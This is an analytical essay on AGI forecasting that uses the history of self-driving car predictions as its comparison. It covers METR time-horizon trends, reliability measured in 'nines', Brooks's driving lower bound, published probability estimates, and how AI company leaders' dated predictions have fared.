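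The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

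Some doublings may be harder than others, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AIs. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If doublings differ this much within software, counting them is a rough way to compare software with driving.

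Cars also needed far higher reliability than a 50% horizon measures. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It expects the trend at high reliability to resemble the trend at 50%, since the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That must be true if failures come at a constant rate, because halving the rate doubles the horizon at every level of success. But an AI with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have a 99.9% horizon of only about one minute. On the curve METR uses, with the average steepness it found for software, it would be about 15 seconds.

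Both of those numbers are extrapolations far beyond the data, and AI failures on software tasks do not look random. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI that fails in this way can be very reliable on tasks that someone has already checked it can do, much as a robotaxi can be on streets its company has selected.

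### How long a thousandfold improvement takes

Suppose a system fails once an hour on average, and has to get to once in a thousand hours. Its success rate on one-hour trips has to rise from 37% to 99.9%. That is a thousandfold gain, which takes three nines or almost exactly ten doublings, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At 0.6 doublings a year it takes

10 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 17 years.

With a doubling every four months, it takes 40 months, or 3.3 years.

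| Doubling time | Time for one nine (3.3 doublings) | Time for a thousandfold gain (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months, METR's estimate for Tesla | 5.5 years | 17 years |
| 7 months, METR's original trend for software | 1.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 4 months | 1.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 months | 7 months | 1.7 years |

The same gap in reliability can therefore take a few years or a generation to close, depending on the pace of progress. Anyone in 2015 who knew that the cars needed three more nines of reliability, but expected them to come as quickly as progress on the fastest-improving AI tests, would still have been badly wrong about the date.

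METR's estimate for Tesla, however, is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's recollection. At 0.6 doublings a year, each nine takes five and a half years, but he says Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there. That would mean a doubling every nine months for two nines, or every six months for three. If he is right, Tesla's cars improved about as fast as METR's original trend for software, and driving took long mainly because it needed so many nines.

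The two accounts mostly cover different years. Tesla first let a small group of customers use the system on city streets in October 2020, and Karpathy left the company in 2022, so most of the owners' reports must come from the end of his time there or later. Tesla may have been improving faster in the years he describes, when the system was worse and there were more common mistakes to correct. In that case the nines did not all take the same time, however much work each one took.

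They may also have counted different failures. A team inside the company can measure how often the software misses a stop sign or misreads a lane. Each part can gain several nines while the whole car gains fewer, because the remaining failures come from the parts that have improved least. Owners report only whether they had to take over during a drive, for any reason. Karpathy did not say what his nines referred to, and he added, "I don't know what it is, but multiple nines of iteration."

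Neither figure is very reliable. METR's at least comes from a record that other people can check, but the biases in that record could easily change and distort the trend. Karpathy saw the work firsthand, but he was estimating from memory three years later. Tesla's true rate may well be between one and three nines in five years. At that rate, a company whose car failed once an hour would need five to 15 years to make failures a thousand times rarer.

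## Must AI be able to drive anywhere before it can reach AGI?

An AI that could do everything a person can do would be able to drive a car, so AGI in that sense can't arrive before machines can drive wherever people do. Brooks made this argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* in May 2019, after reading that Chris Urmson, who by then ran the self-driving start-up Aurora, expected driverless cars to join American roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years". Urmson had good reason to be optimistic about such cars. Brooks reasoned that if even he thought driving would take until 2049 or later, AGI had to be at least as far away.

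Many people expected human-level AI much sooner. At a 2018 conference on the subject, 37% of survey respondents thought it would come within five to ten years.

### The lower bound

Brooks set out the logic in replies to readers' comments. AGI includes the ability to drive, so it takes at least as long to build as a machine that only drives. In terms of F(t), the probability of arrival by time t,

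F_AGI(t) ≤ F_driving(t) for every t.

If AGI means what Brooks means by it, someone who sees an even chance of AGI by 2032 must also see at least an even chance of a machine that can drive anywhere by then. He told one reader that a system that can't do things people can learn to do, such as driving, is not as general as a person and so is not AGI. He was not sure of the reverse, that a Level 5 car would need full AGI, but admitted he might be too optimistic about that.

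The inequality links two forecasts but doesn't show which one to change. Brooks started with a late date for driving and moved his AGI forecast later. Someone with good reasons to expect AGI early could just as logically move the driving forecast earlier, since an AGI might solve whatever problems had delayed the cars. Christiano allowed for something like this in 2023. He gave a roughly 80% chance of human-level driving within ten years, and thought it reasonably likely that explosive technological change driven by AI would come first.

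Brooks also claimed more than his bound supports. For a book by Martin Ford, 18 people had given dates for AGI that averaged 2099, and Brooks called these experts "wildly optimistic". But a bound between 2049 and 2069 is compatible with 2099. His criticism relied on his belief that driving is "a very low bound", meaning that AGI is much harder, and he did not estimate how much harder. His own answer in the book was 2200. He had since moved it to 2300, and he told a reader that this was meant to illustrate how inane it is to predict such dates at all.

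### What Urmson meant by 30 to 50 years

The weakest premise is the estimate of 30 to 50 years. In an April 2019 interview with The Verge, *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars?*, Urmson expected small deployments within five years and then a gradual phase-in over 30 to 50 years. He told Slate much the same that June. According to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*, he expected driverless cars in a handful of cities and towns in about five to ten years and "everywhere" in 30 to 50. He expected the early deployments of a few hundred or a few thousand vehicles to prove that the technology worked.

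Urmson was therefore describing how long the cars would take to spread. Brooks's bound concerns ability, because an AGI must be able to drive but need not have replaced the world's cars. Even if somebody built a perfect automated driver in 2030, owners might take decades to replace their vehicles.

A reader cited several of Urmson's nearer-term forecasts to Brooks, including that there would be tens of thousands of vehicles within five years. Brooks replied that the early services would operate only in limited areas and that Urmson was clear about Level 5 being 30 to 50 years away. But Urmson did not mention Level 5 when he gave The Verge that figure. Brooks may be right that cars can't be everywhere until they can handle everything, but neither interview gives a date for the first car that can. Without that date, the argument shows only that AGI will come no earlier than a car that can drive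 anywhere.

Brooks was right to doubt the tens of thousands, which Waymo has still not reached. Urmson was right about small deployments, which began 18 months after the Verge interview.

### A forecast of 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes a more elaborate case for late AGI, using driving as evidence of how hard AI is in general. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, entered it in a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. They were forecasting AI that could do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, including the cost of any robot body. They listed ten things that had to go right by 2043, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities together.

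| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns new jobs faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
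| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" uses driving, along with walking, radiology and the simulation of a worm with 302 neurons, mainly to support its 60% estimate that the necessary algorithms will be invented. The paper calls self-driving AI "child's play" compared to AGI, noting that people have trained orangutans, rats and even goldfish to drive in a limited way. Yet 16 years after the DARPA Urban Challenge, automated driving had not affected the job market for taxi drivers. The paper also lists 31 driving forecasts, starting with a 1940 book that expected self-driving by 1960, and grades 27 of them as overoptimistic.

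They also attributed the delay to the difficulty of collecting training data. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, could play 44 million games in nine hours, and a simple rule determined the winner of each. A car company has to pay for fleets, staff and years of driving to find out what its software gets wrong, and its simulators are only as accurate as their models of the road. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect many other jobs to have the same problem, some with far less data than driving.

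Allyn-Feuer had some standing to say this. By his own account, he predicted in 2016 that the long tail of unusual situations would keep Level 4 cars from being commercial, or close to it, by 2021. He counts that prediction as correct, and it was for the carmakers, but Waymo was already selling driverless rides near Phoenix in 2020.

### The objection from their own view of driving

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders added in a footnote that they would not be surprised if self-driving became a commercial success that decade. One of them regularly rode in Cruise's driverless cars and thought they worked "marvelously" compared with earlier ones. Christiano objected that if human-level driving was reasonably likely within ten years, its absence in 2023 was a poor reason to think AGI very unlikely within 20.

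Sanders replied that he had a demanding standard in mind. He thought a tourist driving in an unfamiliar American city would probably still drive better than a self-driving car in 2030. If robotaxis were by then common across the United States but rare elsewhere, and few people owned a self-driving car, his view of AGI would not change. A rapid expansion across all countries would make him expect AGI sooner. His position is consistent, and Waymo's growth in 2026 looks closer to the first outcome.

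Christiano's objection about computing power is stronger. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Christiano thought the computers in self-driving cars performed about 10¹⁴. If driving used only 1% of a brain, it would need at least 10¹⁸ operations a second by their estimate, or 10,000 times what the cars had. Anyone who believed that should have been amazed if the cars ever worked, and could learn little about missing algorithms from their failures. The delay in self-driving cars therefore can't fully support both the claim that the algorithms are missing and the claim that the computers are far too slow.

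Sanders conceded that this was a good argument, but suggested that a car restricted to prepared routes might need much less computing power than a driver who can go anywhere. If Christiano's figure was about right, Waymo's later safety record is evidence against the high estimate, at least for mapped streets.

Driving also affects the 0.4% estimate less than the space it gets in the paper suggests. Raising the probabilities for algorithms and fast learning to 100% would increase the product to only 1.7%. Most of the reason the estimate is so low is running costs, chip production and the possible derailments. Christiano doubted that those probabilities should be multiplied, because a war or a chip shortage would make AGI harder to build by 2043 but not impossible.

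### Is driving easy?

Both versions of the argument assume that driving is among the easier things people do. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts but could not match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. For a chess-playing robot, for example, picking up a piece is harder than choosing a winning move.

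Moravec used evolution to explain why sensing and moving are harder for machines than abstract thought. Animals have had about a billion years to become good at sensing and moving, and people do both without noticing the effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are bad at it, so matching them may be much easier for a machine.

If Moravec was right, the driving goldfish are evidence that moving around without hitting things is hard to engineer, because animals evolved that skill over a very long time. The unfinished worm simulation fits this view better than the idea that tiny brains do easy things.

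Christiano relies on Moravec's paradox when he says driving could be as hard for a machine as science or engineering. If so, AI might do a scientist's work while still driving badly, and forecasters could learn little from slow progress with cars about when AI will do that work. He only needs it to be unclear whether driving or reasoning is harder, which is a weaker claim than Moravec's that reasoning is easy.

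Even the paradox may not be a reliable guide. In January 2026 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had tested it. A test would compare how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI. Plenty of tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses, and plenty seem hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers find these less interesting and seldom discuss them. That leaves the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes difficulty for one seem to predict ease for the other.

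Narayanan also notes that people cited computer vision as an example of the paradox until the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012. His criticism weakens both the forecast that reasoning must come first and, equally, Brooks's confidence that driving is a very low bound, because both depend on ranking tasks by difficulty before anyone has automated them.

### What came first

By late 2026, AI had advanced much further in mathematics than in driving. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof's construction is completely new. In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture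 about quantum computers. Its AI system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026).

That same month California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and robotaxis still operate only in areas their operators have prepared. Almost any adult can learn to drive across an unfamiliar city, while very few could even follow either proof, so someone who ranked the tasks by human effort would have expected self-driving cars to come first.

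AI's abilities have developed in a less tidy order than the paradox suggests, though. Waymo's driverless taxis, which drive only under restricted conditions, came six years before these research-level proofs, but AI still can't drive without such restrictions. Reasoning also developed unevenly, since computers beat the best chess players in the 1990s but took decades more to settle major conjectures.

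The difficulty of checking answers explains this pattern better than evolution does. A chess program gets the result as soon as a game ends, and both of the 2026 proofs have versions that the proof-checking software Lean can check. A car's developers can't check a judgement about a police officer's gesture so easily, and the mistakes that matter most are rare. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made this point about driving, and Narayanan suggests something similar about law, where AI can't write millions of arguments and have them marked quickly and accurately.

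Narayanan also wrote in January that AI reasoning that could replace experts in open-ended fields, including scientific research, was "still very much unsolved". The proofs make that hard to defend for mathematics. They weaken his claim about law less, because no program can check a legal argument the way Lean checks a proof.

*AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* attributes part of the gap between the two fields to robotics having fewer people and resources. That may be true of robots that fold clothes, but it doesn't fit driving very well, because companies had spent about $100 billion on self-driving cars by 2022.

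### AGI with and without physical work

AGI in Brooks's sense requires machines to have every skill that people can learn, so it can't arrive before they acquire the last one. Driving probably won't be the last. Brooks notes that a car has three main controls, for steering, engine power and braking, while a humanoid robot has around 80 joints and also has to balance. He expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. According to Fortune (2025), speakers at a December 2025 conference warned that many robots able to do a backflip still struggled to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water.

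Anyone who defines AGI to include all physical work and expects it by 2030 should also expect cars that can drive anywhere and robots with capable hands by then. Waymo's dependence on mapped areas is a good reason to doubt such a forecast, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because a sudden advance in general AI might produce all of these things at about the same time.

Under less strict definitions, which cover "most" or "nearly all" valuable work, an AI could be a poor driver and still qualify if it could do enough other jobs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made robots a separate requirement because so much human work needs a body. Christiano replied that how good the robots must be depends on the AI controlling them. A very capable AI could manage with existing robot bodies, while a weak one would need bodies far better than a human's.

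If a definition of AGI counts only work done at a computer, AI could meet it without being able to drive. A model could do research for a year without being able to react to a child running into the road. Christiano argues that if physical tasks turn out to be extremely hard, the main route to AGI will be automated research and development, with AI improving AI and then designing the machines for physical work. A car that could drive anywhere might then be one of the results of AGI in the narrower sense. He also thinks a list of things AI can't do is the wrong measure, because an AI could make a similar list about people, who still have a large effect on the economy.

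His route depends on how much of research AI can do without physical work. Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and software needs only computers. A new battery or drug needs laboratory work, and if robots are still clumsy, people will have to do much of it at human speed.

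## Which features of the episode recur in AGI forecasting?

People could be forecasting AI that works only at a computer as badly as executives forecast self-driving cars, even though such an AI may never need to drive. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) wrote that the mood in the AI industry felt "a lot like the self-driving industry in 2018". Lee had shared that earlier optimism. He began covering self-driving cars more closely in 2017 because he believed large-scale commercial use was near, and he was excited when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 of its minivans. He came to doubt the dates more than the technology. Two months after making the comparison, he reviewed Waymo's crash record for Ars Technica and concluded that its cars crash much less than human drivers do.

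Checking AGI forecasts for each of the things that went wrong with the self-driving car forecasts is more useful than comparing the moods of the two industries. Moods are hard to compare, and 2018 is an awkward year to set beside January 2025 because self-driving companies were starting to withdraw their dates. If the AI industry had been at the same point in January 2025, its leaders should have spent the next two years pushing back their AGI dates, but several moved them closer.

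### Forecasters with money at stake

Most of the people who gave dates around 2020 for self-driving cars worked for companies that hoped to sell them. The best-known AGI dates also come from companies with something to sell. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that his company had also called AGI close in September 2026, when it opened an institute to study what comes next. According to the newsletter *AGI Forecasting*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, repeated early in 2026 that "Nobel laureate-level" AI would come by 2026 or 2027.

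OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang went further that September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there", and Huang as saying that AGI "has arrived". Huang, whose company sells chips to both the AI and self-driving car industries, had predicted in 2017 that fully autonomous cars would arrive within four years.

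Some of the shorter-term forecasts have already come due. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks 11 predictions, had settled five by September. The prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was the only one of the five to come true. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general. The five do not include OpenAI's goals for automating research, which Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes in Sam Altman's original words.

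| Speaker | Date made | Claim | Target | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, by the site's grading | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
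| Sam Altman | October 2025 | "intern-level AI research assistant" | September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI | Engadget |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | "legitimate AI researcher" | March 2028 | Open, and since reworded | Engadget |
| Dario Amodei | Early 2026 | "Nobel laureate-level" AI | 2026 or 2027 | Open | *AGI Forecasting* |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI exists | Already | No agreed test | AGI Society |
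| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | September 2026 | AGI exists | Already | No agreed test | AGI Society |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years | 2028 or 2029 | Open | Kanchwala |

Much more money depends on AGI forecasts than depended on the ones about self-driving cars. By October 2025 OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure spending, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, and Altman said the company would eventually need hundreds of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The whole self-driving industry had spent about $100 billion by 2022. A company with commitments like OpenAI's needs investors to believe in something far bigger than a chatbot. In his October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy attributed much of the excited talk he saw online to fundraising and to people making money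 from attention.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues more broadly in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that ordinary hype fades when the product fails to appear, while "deep hype" keeps investors interested for much longer because its promise is too distant and vague to check. This description fits fairly well when someone claims that AGI has arrived without defining it, but not when a company promises an automated research intern within 11 months, because anyone can check at the deadline whether the company has delivered it.

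A motive to exaggerate also doesn't show that someone has exaggerated, and people without the motive have given early dates too. In 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Karpathy had left both OpenAI and Tesla when he said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly. Two months later he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* He had nothing to sell when he wrote this, though he didn't give a new date.

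The most important difference from the car episode is in the engineers' views. The engineers Paul Christiano knew in the car industry doubted the predicted dates, but the AGI researchers he most respects expect AGI sooner than he does. So the optimism is not confined to the people who talk to investors. But many researchers at AI companies own shares in them, which can affect even their private opinions.

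Predicting early dates can also hurt the companies, because a government that believes AGI is two years away is more likely to regulate whoever is building it. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organisation that could slow the most advanced development when needed. A company that only wanted to excite investors would not ask for this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. AI companies clearly have money at stake, as self-driving companies did, but it is much less clear how far this has biased their dates.

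### Dates that recede

Elon Musk's AI forecasts are an obvious example of predicted dates being pushed back. He told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than people in less than five years. In March 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he told the World Economic Forum that this might happen by the end of that year, and no later than 2027.

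Musk's dates for AI have slipped more slowly than his dates for self-driving cars, though. Between December 2015 and April 2019, his target for self-driving moved from the end of 2017 to 2020, nearly a year for every year that passed. His target for AI moved by between one and a half and two and a half years over five and a half years, so the predicted wait became shorter. The comparison is rough because the claims were not identical each time.

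Legg's forecast has hardly changed. In a June 2011 interview for the website LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

It would be easy to see this as a man sticking to his forecast, but he has in fact become far more optimistic. A forecaster who gives something a 50% chance by a certain date, and then watches most of the time go by without it, should normally expect it later. Drawing straight lines between Legg's three points gives a 45.6% chance of arrival by late November 2026. If AGI had not arrived by then, his 2011 curve leaves this chance of its arriving before 2028:

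(0.50 − 0.456) ÷ (1 − 0.456) ≈ 8%.

On the same curve, the date with even odds would by now have slipped to about 2040. Legg gives 65% instead of 8%, so either what he has seen since 2011 has greatly raised his estimate, or "Minimal AGI" is an easier target than the one he had in mind then.

The calculation also shows that receding dates aren't always a sign of bad forecasting. Christiano was right to lower his estimate for robotaxis as his deadline approached. Musk's dates for self-driving cars were a sign of bad forecasting because he kept giving short dates with great confidence after earlier ones failed.

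Predicted dates for AGI have moved both later and earlier. In 2025, AI companies' new reasoning models became much better at mathematics and programming but still could not book a flight or organise an event. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* describes a senior employee of an AI company who expected AGI later as a result. Many people changed their minds again around the turn of the year, when they tried the next generation of coding agents. Asked about his forecast in October 2026, Hassabis said, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." By the end of 2018, car industry executives had stopped saying that their forecasts were getting nearer.

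OpenAI says it has met one of its dates. When Altman announced the research-intern goal in October 2025, he called it "plausible" but warned, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the goal, but Fortune (2026) noted that it had done so according to its own metrics. Ford, Nissan and Baidu could not announce similar success when their dates came.

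### Definitions that loosen as the date nears

Some observers objected as the meaning of "self-driving" narrowed from a car that a family could own to a taxi service. When Waymo's trial in Phoenix was open to only 400 approved people, Brooks argued that calling the cars taxis "would be redefining what a taxi is". In her 2021 paper on overconfidence about AI, Mitchell complained of attempts to "redefine 'full self-driving' into existence". She cited Tesla, which sold a system under that name while telling Californian regulators that it could not drive autonomously.

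Some claims about AGI are looser than that because they don't define the term. Neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, as AGI Society points out. In a January 2026 paper quoted in Tree of Woe's *Well, That Happened Fast*, the venture-capital firm Sequoia admitted that the definition of AGI was "elusive" but announced that AGI was "here, now". Tesla had to tell a regulator what its system could do, but no regulator has asked anything similar about AGI.

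Legg and Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, give dates for AGI that are a year or two apart, but they mean quite different things by it. Legg's date is for "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. He keeps "full AGI" for one that could also match the most exceptional human achievements. Hassabis's standard is closer to full AGI. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 has to work out general relativity.

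But Legg has said publicly which of the two he is forecasting. This is good practice, as it was when a carmaker promised "Level 4" and named the cities. The forecast becomes misleading when other people repeat it without the adjective, much as newspapers left out the limits of Ford's plan for 2021. If something meets Legg's definition in 2027, many news outlets will probably report simply that AGI has arrived.

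OpenAI's research goals are the closest match to what happened with cars. Altman chose them partly to avoid the argument over what AGI means. He aimed to build an automated researcher and specify what would count as one, instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. That was an improvement, since people have a reasonable idea of what an intern or a researcher does, but OpenAI would still decide what counted.

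When OpenAI announced success, it defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To measure progress, it used an AI classifier to sort its researchers' sessions with coding agents into successes and failures, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, which are much shorter than a few days. This doesn't contradict the definition, since an intern also needs help. But OpenAI had not published a pass mark beforehand, and a stricter judge could have used the same data to conclude that it had missed the goal.

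The goal for March 2028 has changed more visibly. In October 2025, by The Decoder's account, OpenAI was aiming for a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects. Eight months later Altman and Pachocki wrote that by then "we may have a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" working in tandem with people. Nobody can say what a significant fraction is. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human labour, so by hours, if not by importance, agents were already doing

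3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 1) ≈ 76%

of the work. On that reading OpenAI met the new version of the goal 19 months early.

The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* treats the rewording as a retreat but leaves open whether the reasons were technical. Altman and Pachocki gave a non-technical reason, that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and they may well mean it. A carmaker that limited its taxis to a few districts did so because the cars could not drive reliably elsewhere, whereas an AI company might keep people in charge of a system that could work without them. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether an AI company is limiting its system by choice or because the system needs supervision. By September OpenAI was again writing about "an automated AI researcher", now one that works under human supervision.

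People who doubt that AGI is close sometimes shift the standard in the other direction, making it harder to meet. Each time AI systems have passed a proposed test, somebody has proposed a harder one. This is often fair, because the old test turned out to measure less than people had hoped, but it makes the doubters' position hard to refute too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sensibly listed ten tasks in advance and agreed that an AI that could do eight would be strong evidence of generality. Few people who give dates for AGI have committed to criteria like these.

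### From one impressive result to general ability

In December 2024 OpenAI previewed its o3 model. It scored so well on a prominent benchmark that some people immediately asked whether it was AGI (Fortune, 2024). François Chollet, who created the benchmark, said it was not.

Mitchell calls the mistake Chollet warned against the "first-step fallacy", the belief that any advance on a narrow task is a step along a continuous path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took the phrase from the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and illustrated it with his brother Stuart's remark that it was like calling the first monkey to climb a tree progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, its quiz program Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, all of which people had called a first step or a step towards something much larger. Visitors who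 concluded from one perfect ride in a Google car that driverless cars were close made a similar mistake.

Mitchell thinks the fallacy helps explain why AI has gone through "springs" of optimism and investment followed by "winters". In 1958 the US Navy expected an early neural network to become a machine that could walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. Two years later the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the early 1970s, government reviews in Britain and the United States were scathing about the field's prospects, and funding fell sharply. It rose again in the 1980s for "expert systems", programs that applied rules written by human specialists, then fell when those programs couldn't handle situations their authors hadn't thought of. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised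 her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

As early as 1984, the AI researcher Drew McDermott imagined that funding might collapse within five years "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", and that the disappointment would make it impossible to get money for anything connected with AI. An AI winter did begin about five years later.

In 2021, Mitchell expected the cycle to continue, but so far no AI winter has followed. Autonomous vehicles again failed to arrive on time, and in 2022 investors gave up on several of the companies building them, yet funding for AI as a whole grew enormously. That funding could still dry up, and five years is not long compared with the earlier cycles.

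One of her examples has also aged badly. GPT-3, which she cited as a supposed step towards general intelligence, was an early member of the family of language models that today's systems developed from, and by 2026 OpenAI was publishing AI proofs of major mathematical conjectures. Whatever AGI turns out to need, GPT-3 was clearly a step towards systems that can do far more kinds of work than it could. The reasoning is still unsound. People who saw GPT-3 as such a step in 2020 were right, but somebody using the same reasoning about Watson would have been wrong, and nobody can tell from the first impressive result whether a system will lead further.

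People still reason this way, and the uneven results of recent systems can easily mislead them. AGI Society lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 97.6% on the hardest level of a research mathematics test but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer. It was also tested on ARC-AGI-3, a newer relative of Chollet's benchmark in which an AI must explore unfamiliar game-like worlds and work out their rules. It scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The organisation behind the test had warned in advance that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

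The unevenness continues within a single job, so success at one kind of task can be a poor guide to another. A second instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covered its agents' work in October, when they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that they failed 75% of the time at writing code for serving models to users.

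*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider pattern in which AI passed human experts between 2023 and 2026 on a growing number of tasks with clear limits and checkable answers, while people kept a decisive lead in reliability over long periods and on new problems. The claim about people's lead already needs updating, at least for mathematics, after the autumn's proofs. Reliability over long periods most resembles the problem in driving.

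Still, people who judge AI in 2026 have much better evidence than passengers in a demonstration car had. A benchmark covers many more tasks than a single ride on a route someone else chose. More importantly, anyone can use the products. The programmers who changed their minds at the end of 2025 had tried the agents on their own work. In 2016, hardly anyone outside the companies could use a driverless car for their own trips and see where it failed.

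### Human help that observers do not see

A robotaxi passenger sees an empty driver's seat but not the remote staff who advise the car. Similarly, an investor who reads that an AI agent did a day's work may not know that a person corrected it halfway through.

OpenAI's figures on its own use of its AI agents allow a rough comparison with robotaxis. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, or at least once per eight to 16 hours of human-equivalent work. The true rate is probably higher, since a task with five corrections counts the same as a task with one, and the figure leaves out failed tasks. Waymo's remote staff help with about four stops per hundred rides in California, or roughly one per eight hours of driving if a ride lasts 20 minutes. By this measure, the agents seem to need help at least about as often as robotaxis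 do.

Some human work happens before the agent starts. Researchers choose the problem, and at OpenAI high-level planning was still only a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote in August. Companies that buy AI may also need people on site. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has set up a subsidiary to send engineers to client companies to fit AI into the companies' work, and takes this as a tacit admission that putting AI to use is much harder than offering a chatbot. If such a client later reports large savings from AI, outsiders may not know how much of the savings came from the engineers' work.

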